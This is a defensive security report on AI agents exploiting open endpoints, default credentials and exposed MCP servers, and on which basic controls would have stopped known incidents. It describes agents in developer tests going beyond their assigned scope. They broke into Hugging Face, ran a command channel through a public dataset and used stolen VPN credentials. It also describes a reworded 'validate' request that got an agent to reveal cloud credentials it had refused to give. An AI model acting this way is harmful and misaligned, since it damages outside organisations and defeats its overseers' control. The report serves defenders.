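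The university study offers a little evidence that agents stay within explicit limits. Their instructions listed the permitted addresses and prohibited all others, and the researchers saw no agent leave that scope. Break-ins did occur during Anthropic's tests, where the prompt had set no such limit. But the university study included only a few agents and ran them for hours rather than months.

Refusals depended partly on the software around the model. Claude Code refused the task when running on Claude Sonnet 4, but ARTEMIS used the same model for its sub-agents and had no refusals. With GPT-5, MAPTA refused and the other ARTEMIS configuration did not. A system's owner cannot know which software surrounds the model sending requests.

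### The same network before and after hardening

To learn how much basic controls help, researchers would run the same agent on the same network twice, first as they found it and then after changing the default passwords, closing unneeded endpoints and replacing shared credentials with separate ones. Everything else, including the time limit, would have to stay the same.

The university nearly provided this test. It repaired all the reported weaknesses before the paper appeared, but Lin and colleagues do not report a second round of testing. Comparing The Last Ones with Zero Energy cannot replace it, because the two networks differ in much more than their controls and AISI reported results for different models on each. AISI's next version of Zero Energy may help. It will isolate parts of the network from each other more strongly, and AISI plans to start models both inside and outside the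 network. If the two Astra models attempt that version, their results could show what at least one kind of hardening achieves.

Success rates would measure only part of the benefit. If an agent took 20 minutes to enter the original network and two days to enter the repaired one, it would have succeeded both times, but the repairs would have given the owner more time to notice it.

Subtracting the repaired weaknesses from an agent's findings also doesn't show the effect of the repairs, because the agent would have spent the time looking for harder weaknesses instead. In the trials with hints, ARTEMIS tended to miss the intended weakness when it had found an easier one on the same machine, apparently because it reported the easier one and moved on. The mixed ARTEMIS configuration had two to four valid findings besides the basic ones, and it might have had more if the basic weaknesses had been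 repaired beforehand.

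## How common open endpoints and weak passwords are

The university network in the ARTEMIS study had default passwords and open endpoints despite monthly scans, but one network is weak evidence about the rest of the internet. Several companies have tried to measure the problem more widely. Most start from Shodan or Censys, search engines that send requests to addresses across the internet and store the replies. A researcher searches the stored replies for text typical of a certain program, then sends a few more requests to confirm what is running at those addresses.

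The results depend heavily on what a company means by "exposed". The word may mean that a system responds at all, that it describes its functions to unauthenticated users, that it returns real data, or that the data are sensitive. The health endpoint that ARTEMIS reported was exposed in the first sense and apparently harmless.

### Scans for MCP servers

MCP servers are easy to find because they all respond to the same opening message, or handshake. A client can then request a list of tools, which gives each tool's name, description and required input. An agent can therefore start using an unfamiliar server straight away.

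The security company Knostic searched Shodan in July 2025 with more than 100 filters and found 1,862 servers. Goldberg reports in *Exposing the Unseen* that the team checked 119 of them by hand and that all 119 listed their tools without a login. This result is poor evidence of how many operators protect their servers, because Knostic looked for servers that answered a handshake without a login, so a protected server had little chance of entering the sample. If the 119 had been a random sample, the same result would mean that the share of servers that refused was very probably below 2.5%.

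| Company | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic | July 2025 | Servers that answered an anonymous handshake | 1,862 |
| Trend Micro | Not given | Servers with neither login nor encryption | 492 |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | Services that answered in the MCP protocol | 12,520 on 8,758 addresses |

Trend Micro's figure of 492 servers, from TrendAI's *MCP Security*, is based on the narrowest definition. Together, those servers offered 1,402 tools, and more than 90% gave direct read access to the data behind the server.

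Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* has the largest count, with more than 21,000 MCP services by 6 May. Censys had begun collecting the data only on 24 April, so most of the increase in the count probably came from the scanner reaching more of the internet. The count also includes many near-duplicates. One address hosted 177 services, and 43% of all services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other.

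When Censys probed the 12,520 services, 11,379 (91%) listed at least one tool. Censys sorted the services by the names of their tools, putting 1,056 in a group that offers direct database queries and 687 in a group that controls the underlying system. About 90 services had a tool with a name such as "run_command". Censys never ran the tools, so some may do nothing or may require a login to use.

The security company Wiz did call some tools, but none that could change or delete data. According to Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, 80% of cloud environments contain MCP, and about one in six of those, or around 13% of all environments, expose at least one server to the internet. Of the exposed servers, about 70% gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools, 42% returned real data and 10% exposed a sensitive system. Wiz does not state how many servers it tested. Its percentages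 are still the most useful of the four companies' results, because they separate servers that only list their tools from those that return data or expose a sensitive system. Counting every server that lists its tools would overstate the share that expose a sensitive system about sevenfold.

### Why these servers are open

MCP servers were generally meant to run on the user's own computer or inside a trusted network. On a single computer, the agent starts the server as a local program and exchanges text with it directly, so the server doesn't need a login to keep outsiders out. An administrator who moves the server to a cloud machine so that colleagues can share it may set it to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which means every network connection the machine has, including any public one. The server still works as before, so the administrator may not notice that strangers can now call it too.

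A server can comply fully with the protocol without requiring a login. The protocol's first version, from November 2024, had no authentication mechanism. The March 2025 version added support for OAuth 2.1, a standard under which a user logs in with an identity provider and the client receives a token with limited permissions. The specification recommends OAuth 2.1 but leaves authentication optional, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which reported on a scan by the security company Bitsight. Many servers are built on a library called FastMCP, which includes an authentication mechanism, but TrendAI found that very few of those it examined used the mechanism.

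Wiz partly blames outdated software, because nearly all the servers it found used the 2024 version of MCP. Censys found almost the reverse, with 89.4% on the March 2025 version and 8.3% on the 2024 version. The results may differ because the scanners proposed different versions. In an MCP handshake, the client proposes a version and the server accepts it if supported, so a server that supports both would report the older version to one scanner and the newer version to the other. The difference matters little to an owner, because login is optional in the newer version and upgrading does not turn it on.

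### How an open server passes on its own access

An MCP server usually needs a credential to work. For example, if a company wants its agents to answer questions about customers, an administrator might set up an MCP server and store the customer database's password in the server's settings. When an agent calls the server's search tool, the server logs in to the database with that password, runs the search and returns the result.

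The database authenticates the server but has no information about who called the server. If the server does not check who is calling either, a stranger gets the same answers as the company's own agents. The stranger never sees the password, and the database's logs show only the server's usual account making an ordinary request. As Wiz points out, no login fails, so alarms designed to catch password guessing don't go off.

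Wiz found a server that returned a named person's retirement account balance to an anonymous caller. Another gave access to a company's internal issue tracker, which held security cases and some credentials people had written into them. A caller can use the credential stored in a server like these to reach other systems, and may also find more credentials in the data it returns.

Some tools are agents that use a language model with command-line access to the server. Wiz asked one such agent to show its Amazon cloud credentials, and it refused. When Wiz asked it to "validate" the machine's role by retrieving the same information, it returned temporary credentials. They came from the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine gets its own keys and which normally only programs running on the machine can reach. The only authorization check in that setup was the model's judgement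 of how a request sounded.

### Other AI services

MCP servers are a small part of the AI software that companies run on their own machines. *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, May 2026) describes a search by the security company Intruder, which drew its targets from certificate transparency logs, the public records of certificates that websites use for encryption. Many programs were running exactly as installed, without a login, because many of these projects leave authentication off by default, as their source code showed.

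Intruder found more than 90 open instances of platforms for building chatbots and agents, in sectors including government and finance. An outsider could have changed how these bots worked. One platform, Flowise, hid the values of its stored credentials from visitors but let them use the tools connected to those credentials.

In September 2026, the company Mysterium VPN reported finding 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate, according to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026). Such a gate requires a credential before the server sends a page. Many programs instead send a page with a login form, and a scan that looks only for the gate would count them as unprotected. The other 98% are therefore not necessarily open, and the figure cannot be compared with Wiz's 42%.

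A login does not keep people out if anyone can register an account. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* reports that researchers searched for servers running Open WebUI, a popular interface for language models, and found 98 with no login and more than 2,000 others with open registration.

Criminals had already compromised 45 of the 98, using them to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials. Only 11 were working normally, and the state of most of the rest is unclear. The sample is small, but it shows what happened to open endpoints, which makes it better evidence of danger than a count of them. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. The attackers found their targets on Shodan and Censys,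 and attempts began within hours of an endpoint appearing there.

### Applications that people publish without meaning to

The highest share of open systems in any large scan was among applications made with Grok Build, a tool from SpaceXSI, the company formed when SpaceX and xAI merged. A user describes a web application in plain language, and Grok Build writes it and can publish it at an address ending in grok.me. In November 2026, the security company Claroc collected more than 43,500 of these addresses. Cybernews' *Grok's security blind spot exposed users and Musk's company secrets* reports that 37,571 of them led to active applications and that 35,578 of those, or 94.7%, opened without a login.

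TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent* attributes this to a default. A user who publishes an application chooses between "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you", and Claroc found the first already selected. A company representative replied that applications are private until their creators decide to share them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data*. Both accounts can be true if an application is private until its creator presses "Publish" and is then open to anyone with the link unless the creator changes the setting.

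It is harder to tell how many people the default misled. Most of the applications were harmless games, calculators, landing pages and the like, whose creators presumably wanted visitors. No comparable group of users had a closed default, so the 94.7% cannot be divided into deliberate choices and mistakes. SpaceXSI's own employees had left 24 applications open, some containing confidential sales plans. *Grok Build открыл без пароля 35 578 приложений* (2026) reports the company's statement that its employees' accounts start on "Only you". If so, the default did not mislead those employees. They must have changed the setting themselves, perhaps because they trusted the link to stay secret.

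The link was a poor secret. Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* explains that each address contained random words with up to 38 bits of entropy, about as much as eight random lower-case letters. Guessing the address of one particular application would take more than 100 billion attempts on average, but finding any one of the some 37,600 applications in use would take only about seven million. Claroc didn't have to guess, because the random words came before "grok.me" and were therefore part of the domain name. Computers look up domain names through DNS, a public directory system, and several companies store these lookups and let customers search them. Google puts the random part of its sharing links after the domain name, where DNS does not record it.

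About one in ten of the open applications contained personal or internal business information, and Claroc rated roughly 2%, or about 700, as serious. They included a hospital group's staff directory with more than 3,500 names and the results of 3,784 workers' medical examinations. An employee timesheet application sent every visitor's browser code containing 18 usernames and passwords, some for administrators.

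Claroc also built two test applications. One let visitors change a shared contact list without logging in. The other required a Google login but accepted any Google account, so it authenticated visitors without checking whether they were authorized. A scan that counted login pages would have marked the second application as protected.

An earlier search of similar tools found a comparable share of serious cases. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 public items made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, answered that "public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior", according to SOFX's *RedAccess finds 5000 vibe coded apps leaking corporate and medical data*. His reply is fair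 for the 380,000 items as a whole, but it does not address the 5,000 with sensitive data, whose makers probably did not know they had published a company's records.

### One default key on thousands of gateways

Scans reveal much less about weak passwords than about open endpoints. A researcher can find an open endpoint by sending an ordinary request, but testing a password means trying to log in to a stranger's system, which may be a crime. In February 2026, Wiz measured weak passwords on LiteLLM, a gateway that a company places between its applications and the AI providers it pays.

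The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that Wiz found 3,074 gateways through Shodan, and that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted "sk-1234", the example administrator key in LiteLLM's setup guide. In 191 of the 294, nobody had set a key, so they would have accepted any key. Only the other 103 (3.4% of the total) were actually using the default key.

Applying the formula for many systems to this measured rate shows that an agent trying this one key on ten gateways chosen at random from Wiz's list would have had about a 63% chance of getting administrator rights on at least one. A gateway's administrator can read the company's keys for every AI provider it uses, and may also be able to see the prompts and replies that pass through the gateway and use internal tools connected by MCP.

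The setup guide tells operators to replace the key with a long random value before any real use, but it still printed "sk-1234" in September. LiteLLM's security policy treats a missing key as a setup mistake, not a vulnerability. Lovable similarly holds creators responsible for how they configure their applications. The mistake is the operators', but about one in ten makes it, so a program that refused to start until operators set their own key would probably prevent more break-ins than a comment in a guide.

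### Decoys, private networks and sales

When Wiz repeated its LiteLLM search in August, it found more than 85,000 instances, nearly 28 times as many as in February. Wiz believes most were decoys or test systems, so the increase does not measure real growth. Decoys distort both the total and the share of open systems, because their makers want them to look easy to enter. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes decoys that the company runs, including imitations of LiteLLM and Flowise, and another company's scanner could easily count them as real. Censys found a server called "prod-corp-mcp-server" that offered what looked like production database settings and many API keys. None of the data appeared genuine, and Censys concluded that the server was most likely a decoy.

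Public scans also undercount, because they cannot see a printer, database or MCP server on a private network that only a company's own staff can reach. Five of the 12 subnets in the university study required a VPN, so an internet scan would have missed everything on them. An agent inside the network can reach such systems, and their owners may have protected them less carefully because they assumed outsiders couldn't. No scan described here gives a count for private networks. This is a serious gap because many companies will run their agents there.

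Nearly all the companies that counted these openings sell products that find or close them, so they have a reason to define "exposed" broadly and publicise the worst examples. This is a good reason to distrust a percentage without a stated method, such as Mysterium VPN's 2%, but it does not account for the confirmed cases. SpaceXSI removed its employees' applications, Wiz received real data from servers it had no permission to use, and 45 of the Open WebUI servers were running malware.

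The scans show that an unskilled person could enter thousands of systems, and that anyone can look up the systems' addresses. They cannot be used to estimate how common open endpoints and weak passwords are across all systems or in any one organisation.

### Why records of break-ins give different percentages

Security companies also publish the share of past break-ins that began with a weak, missing or stolen credential. That share can be far higher or lower than the share of systems with such a weakness. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems have a default password and intruders break into half of them in a year. They also break into 1% of the other 900 through software flaws. Of the 59 break-ins, 50 (85%) began with a default password, although only 10% of the systems had one.

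The result also depends on whose break-ins a company investigates. If its clients are large firms that changed their default passwords long ago, it will see few cases that began with one. A cloud provider whose customers include many small teams will see more missing passwords. Definitions differ too, because one investigator may count a password stolen through a fake login page as a stolen credential and another as phishing. Two reports can therefore give very different percentages for the same year and both be accurate about the cases they cover.

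## Which basic controls matter most

The percentages of past break-ins attributed to each cause are a poor guide to what an owner should fix first, because they depend heavily on whose cases a company counted. Owners can learn more by asking how each control works, what it costs, how it fails, and whether it would have changed the outcome of known incidents.

### Taking endpoints off the network

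An owner can take a service off the public internet by switching it off, setting it to accept connections only from its own machine, or putting it behind a firewall or VPN. Outsiders then can't reach it, so they can't get in through a default password, a missing login, or a software flaw that nobody has discovered yet. The protection against undiscovered flaws makes this control unusually valuable against capable agents. In the campaign that NorForge observed, the agents could exploit a subtle flaw in the control panel only because the panel was on the public internet.

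Removing public access is easy when nobody outside needs the service, as with debug pages, database ports and forgotten test sites. Most of the work is finding out who still uses them. A booking site or an online shop has to stay public, so its owner needs other controls.

Even if an endpoint is not on the internet, an agent may be able to reach it indirectly. In server-side request forgery, an intruder gets a server to fetch an address that the intruder cannot contact directly. For example, an outsider might use a public web server to query a database behind the firewall. OpenAI's agents used the technique to reach the internet from inside a network. They had no direct connection, but their package store could fetch files from outside, and they made it send requests for them.

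### Authentication on every endpoint

When a server requires authentication, it checks each request for a valid credential before doing anything else. Owners can put this check in a gateway, a server that requests pass through before reaching the others. The gateway then protects new pages even if a programmer forgets to add the check to them, but any route that bypasses the gateway stays open.

Internal endpoints need the check too, because the caller on a private network may be an intruder, or the company's own agent doing something unexpected. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies recommends mutual TLS for calls between agents and services. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the caller presents one too. The guidance also recommends keeping a registry of known agents and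 refusing access to any agent or key not in it.

The main drawback of certificates is the administrative work. Somebody has to issue, renew and revoke them, and a service can stop working when one expires. Authentication achieves little if many callers share one credential or if anyone can register an account.

### Authorization for each record and action

An authorization check tests whether the requester may access a particular record or perform a particular action. The check is easy to write, but programmers have to remember it on every route, and the gym's API lacked it only for cancellations. If programmers have a 2% chance of forgetting the check on each route, independently of the others, an application with 50 routes has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of lacking it on at least one.

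The timing of the check matters as well. The joint guidance describes a customer-support agent that gets its permissions at start-up and reuses them. An intruder who compromises one of its components can call functions that should have required a fresh check. Checking every request prevents this, but it slows each request slightly, and work stops if the checking service fails.

A program with broad rights may also act for someone with few, which engineers call the confused deputy problem. In another of the guidance's examples, an agent that installs security patches can write to almost any file. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Goel recommends tokens that give an agent no more rights than the user it acts for. Goel rates these tokens medium to high for security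 but warns that they need infrastructure to manage them and that narrow ones can complicate legitimate work.

### Unique passwords and second factors

If every device and account has its own random password, a default password from a manual no longer works, and a password stolen from one machine opens only that machine. The owner can also revoke one credential without cutting off everything else. An installation script can set the passwords and a password manager can store them, so the main work is going through the equipment already in place. The control fails when a factory reset brings the default back, or when nobody remembers that a device exists.

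With a second factor, a guessed or leaked password is not enough to log in. However, a fake login page can collect a code from a phone and pass it to the real site within seconds. A hardware key resists this trick because it responds only to the address of the genuine site. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, recommends such phishing-resistant factors for administrators and remote access within the first 30 days of a company's security programme. Koch also recommends reviewing helpdesk reset procedures in the same period, because an intruder who persuades the helpdesk to reset an account doesn't need the key.

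Hardware keys cost money, people lose them, and programs that run unattended can't use them because someone has to touch the key. If a company instead gives a program a second factor whose secret is stored in a file beside the password, an intruder who can read one can read the other.

### Short-lived, narrow credentials for software

Software can instead use credentials that expire quickly and permit very little. A program proves its identity to an issuing service and receives a token that is valid for perhaps 15 minutes and allows one kind of action. When the token expires, the program requests another, and anyone who later finds the old token in a log file cannot use it.

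Most organisations are slow to revoke exposed credentials. The security company GitGuardian reports that 64% of the valid secrets it first found in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. If owners revoked them at a steady rate over those roughly three and a half years, they revoked only about 12% of the remaining valid secrets each year. GitGuardian sells tools that find exposed credentials, so it has a reason to publicise such figures, though a retest of known secrets is harder to inflate than a survey.

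Short-lived tokens do little against an intruder who is already inside. An agent that takes over a running program can request new tokens just as the program does, and at Hugging Face the agents gained administrator-level access so quickly that a token valid for a day would have lasted long enough. Limiting what each credential can access still helps. According to OpenAI, one agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials for a Hugging Face production machine. The credentials let it read details of that machine, but the system that manages the machines refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Other agents got further with other credentials.

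An owner can also tie a token to a private key that stays with the program, so a copied token is useless without the key. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that a NIST post of 27 August 2026 mentions one such method, DPoP. All of these arrangements depend on the service that issues the tokens. If it fails, programs stop. An intruder who steals its signing key can make any token, as agents did with OpenAI's package store on 19 July.

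### Secrets in files, pages and caches

An owner who finds an exposed credential should revoke it before deleting the file, because copies may survive in a project's version history, in caches and on other people's computers. OpenAI's agents found a stranger's login in an archive of a public text-sharing site, where it might have remained even if the original text had been deleted.

To prevent new exposures, a company can turn off debug pages on live systems and move credentials into a secrets manager, a service that gives each program only the credentials it is allowed to use. Scanning tools can search code and logs for text that looks like a key. They are good at detecting keys with a standard format but worse with passwords in ordinary sentences, such as the ones people had typed into the issue tracker that Wiz found.

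Revoking an old key may break a program that nobody remembers, which is probably one reason so many old keys still work. A secrets manager doesn't fully protect credentials, because each program needs some way to identify itself to the manager, and an agent that controls the same machine can often use it too. That would expose the program's credentials, which is still much better than exposing a file with everybody's.

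### Separate networks and limited outbound connections

Firewalls inside a network can stop an intruder on one machine from connecting to the rest. Outbound limits restrict which outside addresses a machine may contact, usually through a list of permitted destinations called an allowlist. These limits make it harder for an intruder to send stolen data out and commands in. When Mythos 5's malicious package ran on a security company's scanner, it sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point on the internet. An allowlist without that address would have blocked the transfer.

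However, an intruder can also send traffic through an allowed destination. After taking over servers at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents installed a script that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face and uploaded the results there. A rule that let those servers contact only their own company's platform would not have stopped it. Intruders with stolen credentials can also get past network restrictions. The agents used stolen VPN credentials to add an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network, which got them past the restrictions around its code repositories.

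This is probably the hardest control to add to an old network, because someone has to work out which connections each program needs, and every mistake interrupts somebody's work.

### Limits on failed attempts

Most login systems can lock or slow an account after repeated failures, and turning this on often requires only a settings change. Counting failures by source address and across the whole service, as well as by account, makes password spraying harder. But a strict lock lets anyone who knows a username lock its owner out by failing on purpose.

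Rate limits also help against requests that succeed. Suppose an online shop lacks an authorization check and an agent requests 10,000 order numbers in sequence. At 100 requests a second, it finishes in under two minutes. If the shop limits each account to ten order lookups a minute, the agent needs almost 17 hours, unless it registers more accounts. But a limit on failed attempts does nothing against a known default password or a leaked key.

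### Logs and decoy credentials

Logs help only if the intruder cannot change them, the owner keeps them long enough, and someone acts on them. The joint guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. Owners also need to decide how long to keep logs, because warnings from AI developers can come late. The co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. By then, an owner who deletes logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the breach to examine.

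Misuse of a valid credential is hard to see in a log because it looks like normal work. GitGuardian cites IBM's finding that companies take up to 186 days to identify breaches that begin with stolen or compromised credentials. A decoy credential makes misuse easier to detect. The owner leaves a fake key where an intruder would look, and since no legitimate program uses it, any attempt to use it is a strong sign of trouble. If a machine holds four real credentials and one decoy, an agent that tries three of the five at random has a 60% chance of trying the decoy.

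Decoys are cheap, but an agent may recognise one or never try it. Staff can also misjudge an alarm, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Ten incidents and ten controls

The table applies the controls to ten incidents, with passwords and second factors in separate rows. It uses short names for some of the systems involved. The debug page belonged to the company that Anthropic's research model entered, and the package scanner belonged to the security company that ran Mythos 5's package. The package store is OpenAI's, where agents found signing-key material on 19 July. The Modal application had no login, and OpenAI's agents took it over. The control panel is from NorForge's campaign, and the patient database is from the attack on a European telecom company.

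| Control | Would have stopped the entry | Would have limited the harm | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint off the public network | Control panel, Modal application | Debug page | Package scanner, patient database |
| Authentication on every endpoint | Modal application, package store | Debug page | Control panel |
| Authorization for each record and action | Gym, PocketOS | None | None |
| Unique credentials, no defaults | Patient database | None | Aur0ra |
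| Second factor for people | None | None | Aur0ra, debug page |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials for software | PocketOS, package scanner | Debug page, Hugging Face | None |
| Secrets removed from files, pages and caches | PocketOS, package scanner, package store | Debug page, Hugging Face | Aur0ra |
| Separate networks, limited outbound connections | Package scanner | Debug page, Hugging Face, Modal application | Aur0ra, control panel, patient database |
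| Limits on failed attempts | None | None | Aur0ra |
| Logs and decoy credentials | None | All except PocketOS | None |

If a row does not list an incident, the control would probably have made no difference to it. These judgements are based on what developers, victims and researchers have published, and some are debatable. Closing the debug page counts only as limiting the harm, because the model also used SQL injection and might have got in that way. The authorization entry for PocketOS assumes that Railway would have required a separate permission to delete a volume. The rating for logs is generous, since they would have helped only if someone had reacted quickly, which nobody could have done in the nine seconds available at PocketOS.

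Aur0ra is often listed under "unclear" because nobody has established where its working passwords came from. If the group guessed them, a limit on attempts might have helped. If it found them in a file, removing the file would have helped. A second factor would have worked in either case, unless the VPN already required one.

### An order of priority

An owner should begin by taking unneeded endpoints off the public network, requiring a login on the rest, and replacing default passwords. Together, these controls would have prevented entry in four of the ten incidents: the control panel, the Modal application, the package store and the patient database. They are also comparatively cheap, and most of the work requires no redesign. The scans also support starting with these controls, because they show how many AI services accept requests from anyone.

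Removing exposed secrets and narrowing the credentials that software uses come next. Together they would have stopped two more entries, at PocketOS and the package scanner, and limited the harm at Hugging Face. Removing secrets would by itself have stopped three entries, more than any other single control, which is an argument for putting it first. But it takes longer, because a company may have thousands of credentials and has to check what depends on each before revoking it. An owner with a token in a readable file that obviously grants too much access should deal with it without waiting for the rest of the list.

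An authorization check would have stopped a seventh entry, the one at the gym. A company that writes its own software should treat adding this check as urgent, particularly where customers can change records. A company that only buys software can rarely add the check itself and has to ask the supplier.

The next step is to require a second factor for every remote login, though some owners should do this earlier. Koch puts identity and email first, ahead of hardening servers. That order suits a company that mainly worries about criminals tricking staff into giving up passwords, and Koch's evidence comes largely from reports on such attacks. None of the ten incidents clearly began that way, but half of them involved agents in developers' tests, where there were no staff to trick and the agents had not been told to try.

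Separate networks and logs would have prevented few of these entries, but they help after an agent has got in. An owner can turn on logging and place a few decoys in the first week, while dividing an old network may take months. Limits on failed login attempts come last only because no known incident clearly depended on whether they were in place, and they are usually worth switching on at once. They may rarely appear in the table because they work, since a login that locks after a few failures gives an agent a reason to try another way in.

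Ten incidents are a small sample, and those with published details are not typical. One more well-documented case of password guessing would change some of the counts. The easiest steps would still belong at the top of the list, because exploiting a default password or an open database takes so little skill.

### What governments and standards bodies ask for

The six agencies published their joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency. The others, besides the Australians, are the American National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The guidance's appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before introducing an agent, including strong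 authentication, least privilege, rate limiting, and credentials that expire when a job is complete. The appendix covers nearly every control in the table but does not rank them, so a small company with limited time gets little help deciding where to begin.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a shorter notice on 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It makes eight recommendations:

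- limit agents' permissions to the minimum their tasks need
- require human approval for sensitive or high-impact actions
- monitor agents' behaviour continuously
- keep logs and audit them
- test the systems regularly, including with simulated attacks
- check third-party tools before using them
- extend agents' autonomy gradually
- isolate agents and control their interactions with other systems

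All eight concern the agents an organisation deploys. For systems that other people's agents might enter, the notice includes only a general reminder about strong cyber security fundamentals, although Hugging Face's systems were in that position.

NIST is working on how agents should identify themselves. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper of 5 February, asks what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys. The paper received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and on 27 October NIST staff and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE published ten design principles that drew on those responses. Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, traceable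 to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and it cannot alter the record of its actions.

These principles address a fault common to several of the incidents. When an agent uses a person's password or shares a key with other agents, the server cannot tell which of them is connecting. But NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project's status as "soliciting comments". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that American federal agencies must now use for AI.) An owner who wants to act this year has to rely on older standards, such as OAuth 2.0 and certificates.

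Product rules are binding and more specific about passwords. Since 29 April 2024, United Kingdom regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act have required that the password of a consumer device that can connect to a network be unique to that device or chosen by its user. A manufacturer can therefore no longer ship every camera with the password "admin". The rules do not cover equipment made only for businesses, such as the Dell server controllers on the university network.

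The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that connect to a network or another device. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. These include a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorised access. A shared factory password would presumably fail to meet them, but the Act regulates passwords in less detail than the British rules do. Both laws mainly affect new products, so a factory password on an older router will stay in place until somebody changes it.

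### When an agent finds an unknown flaw

Strong passwords and closed endpoints did not stop every step of the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package store and then in Hugging Face's own systems. One can reasonably ask whether basic controls are worth much against agents that can do this.

OpenAI says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", but that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that an agent has to defeat them all. For example, if three controls each fail against a determined agent 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of attempts.

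The calculation also shows that layered controls can still fail. If 100 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through all three controls is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. With one control, it would be practically certain. In practice, it is also hard to make controls independent of each other. OpenAI's test environment had several restrictions, but the package store was both the agents' source of software and a route to the internet, so flaws in that one service undermined several of those restrictions.

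OpenAI's plan for hardening its research systems is mostly to apply the basic controls more strictly. It is restricting outbound connections to a short list of destinations and barring high-risk workloads from internet access, direct or through another service, except for a cached service for specific workflows. Code from high-risk models must run inside virtual machines, with network isolation around each machine and a separate layer around the whole cluster. Neither the workloads nor the services they use should be able to change their own network boundaries. OpenAI also removed the package store from the research environment where the tests ran. To detect failures, it is adding sensors and decoys and regularly using its own models to look for weaknesses.

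Under the plan, OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm about it is false. This change seems at least as important as the technical ones, given what happened after the alarm of 27 June. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it made that estimate knowing what the monitor needed to catch, and much of the plan was still in progress when OpenAI published it.

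Basic controls also limit what an intruder can do with an unknown flaw. GitGuardian points out that the flaws got the agents onto a Hugging Face server, but that the agents used credentials from that server to go further. If those credentials had given access to less, the same flaws would have done less damage. Koch makes a related argument about a flaw in the Linux kernel that gives full control of a machine to anyone who can already run programs on it. An outsider cannot exploit the flaw directly, but it becomes serious when combined with a stolen password. Koch therefore advises owners to judge a weakness partly by how easily an intruder can combine it with others.

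### When the system belongs to someone else

Someone who runs an agent can fix their own systems but cannot change the passwords on other people's. Andrew Bird, for example, could not add an authorization check to his gym's software. To protect systems like that, the operator has to limit which systems the agent can reach and tell it clearly what it may do.

On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten practices for developers who train and test agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they are voluntary. The practices include least privilege, infrastructure that developers use once and discard, and strict allowlists enforced at a monitored gateway, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Developers should design these controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Mitiga's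 co-founder objects in TechRadar that the document leaves out the outside organisations that agents have entered. That is a fair description of its scope, but strictly confining agents would also be the best protection for those organisations.

A gateway works better than an instruction because it does not depend on the agent's judgement. But it also makes many useful tasks impossible, such as comparing prices across the web, which requires visiting sites nobody listed in advance. For such work, the operator has to rely more on instructions and review. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet in the incidents it disclosed in July if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

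After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its assigned task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary measurements, this tendency could fall to less than 1% of its level under the lighter instructions used in research when the model ran with the software and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions before they run would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI checked.

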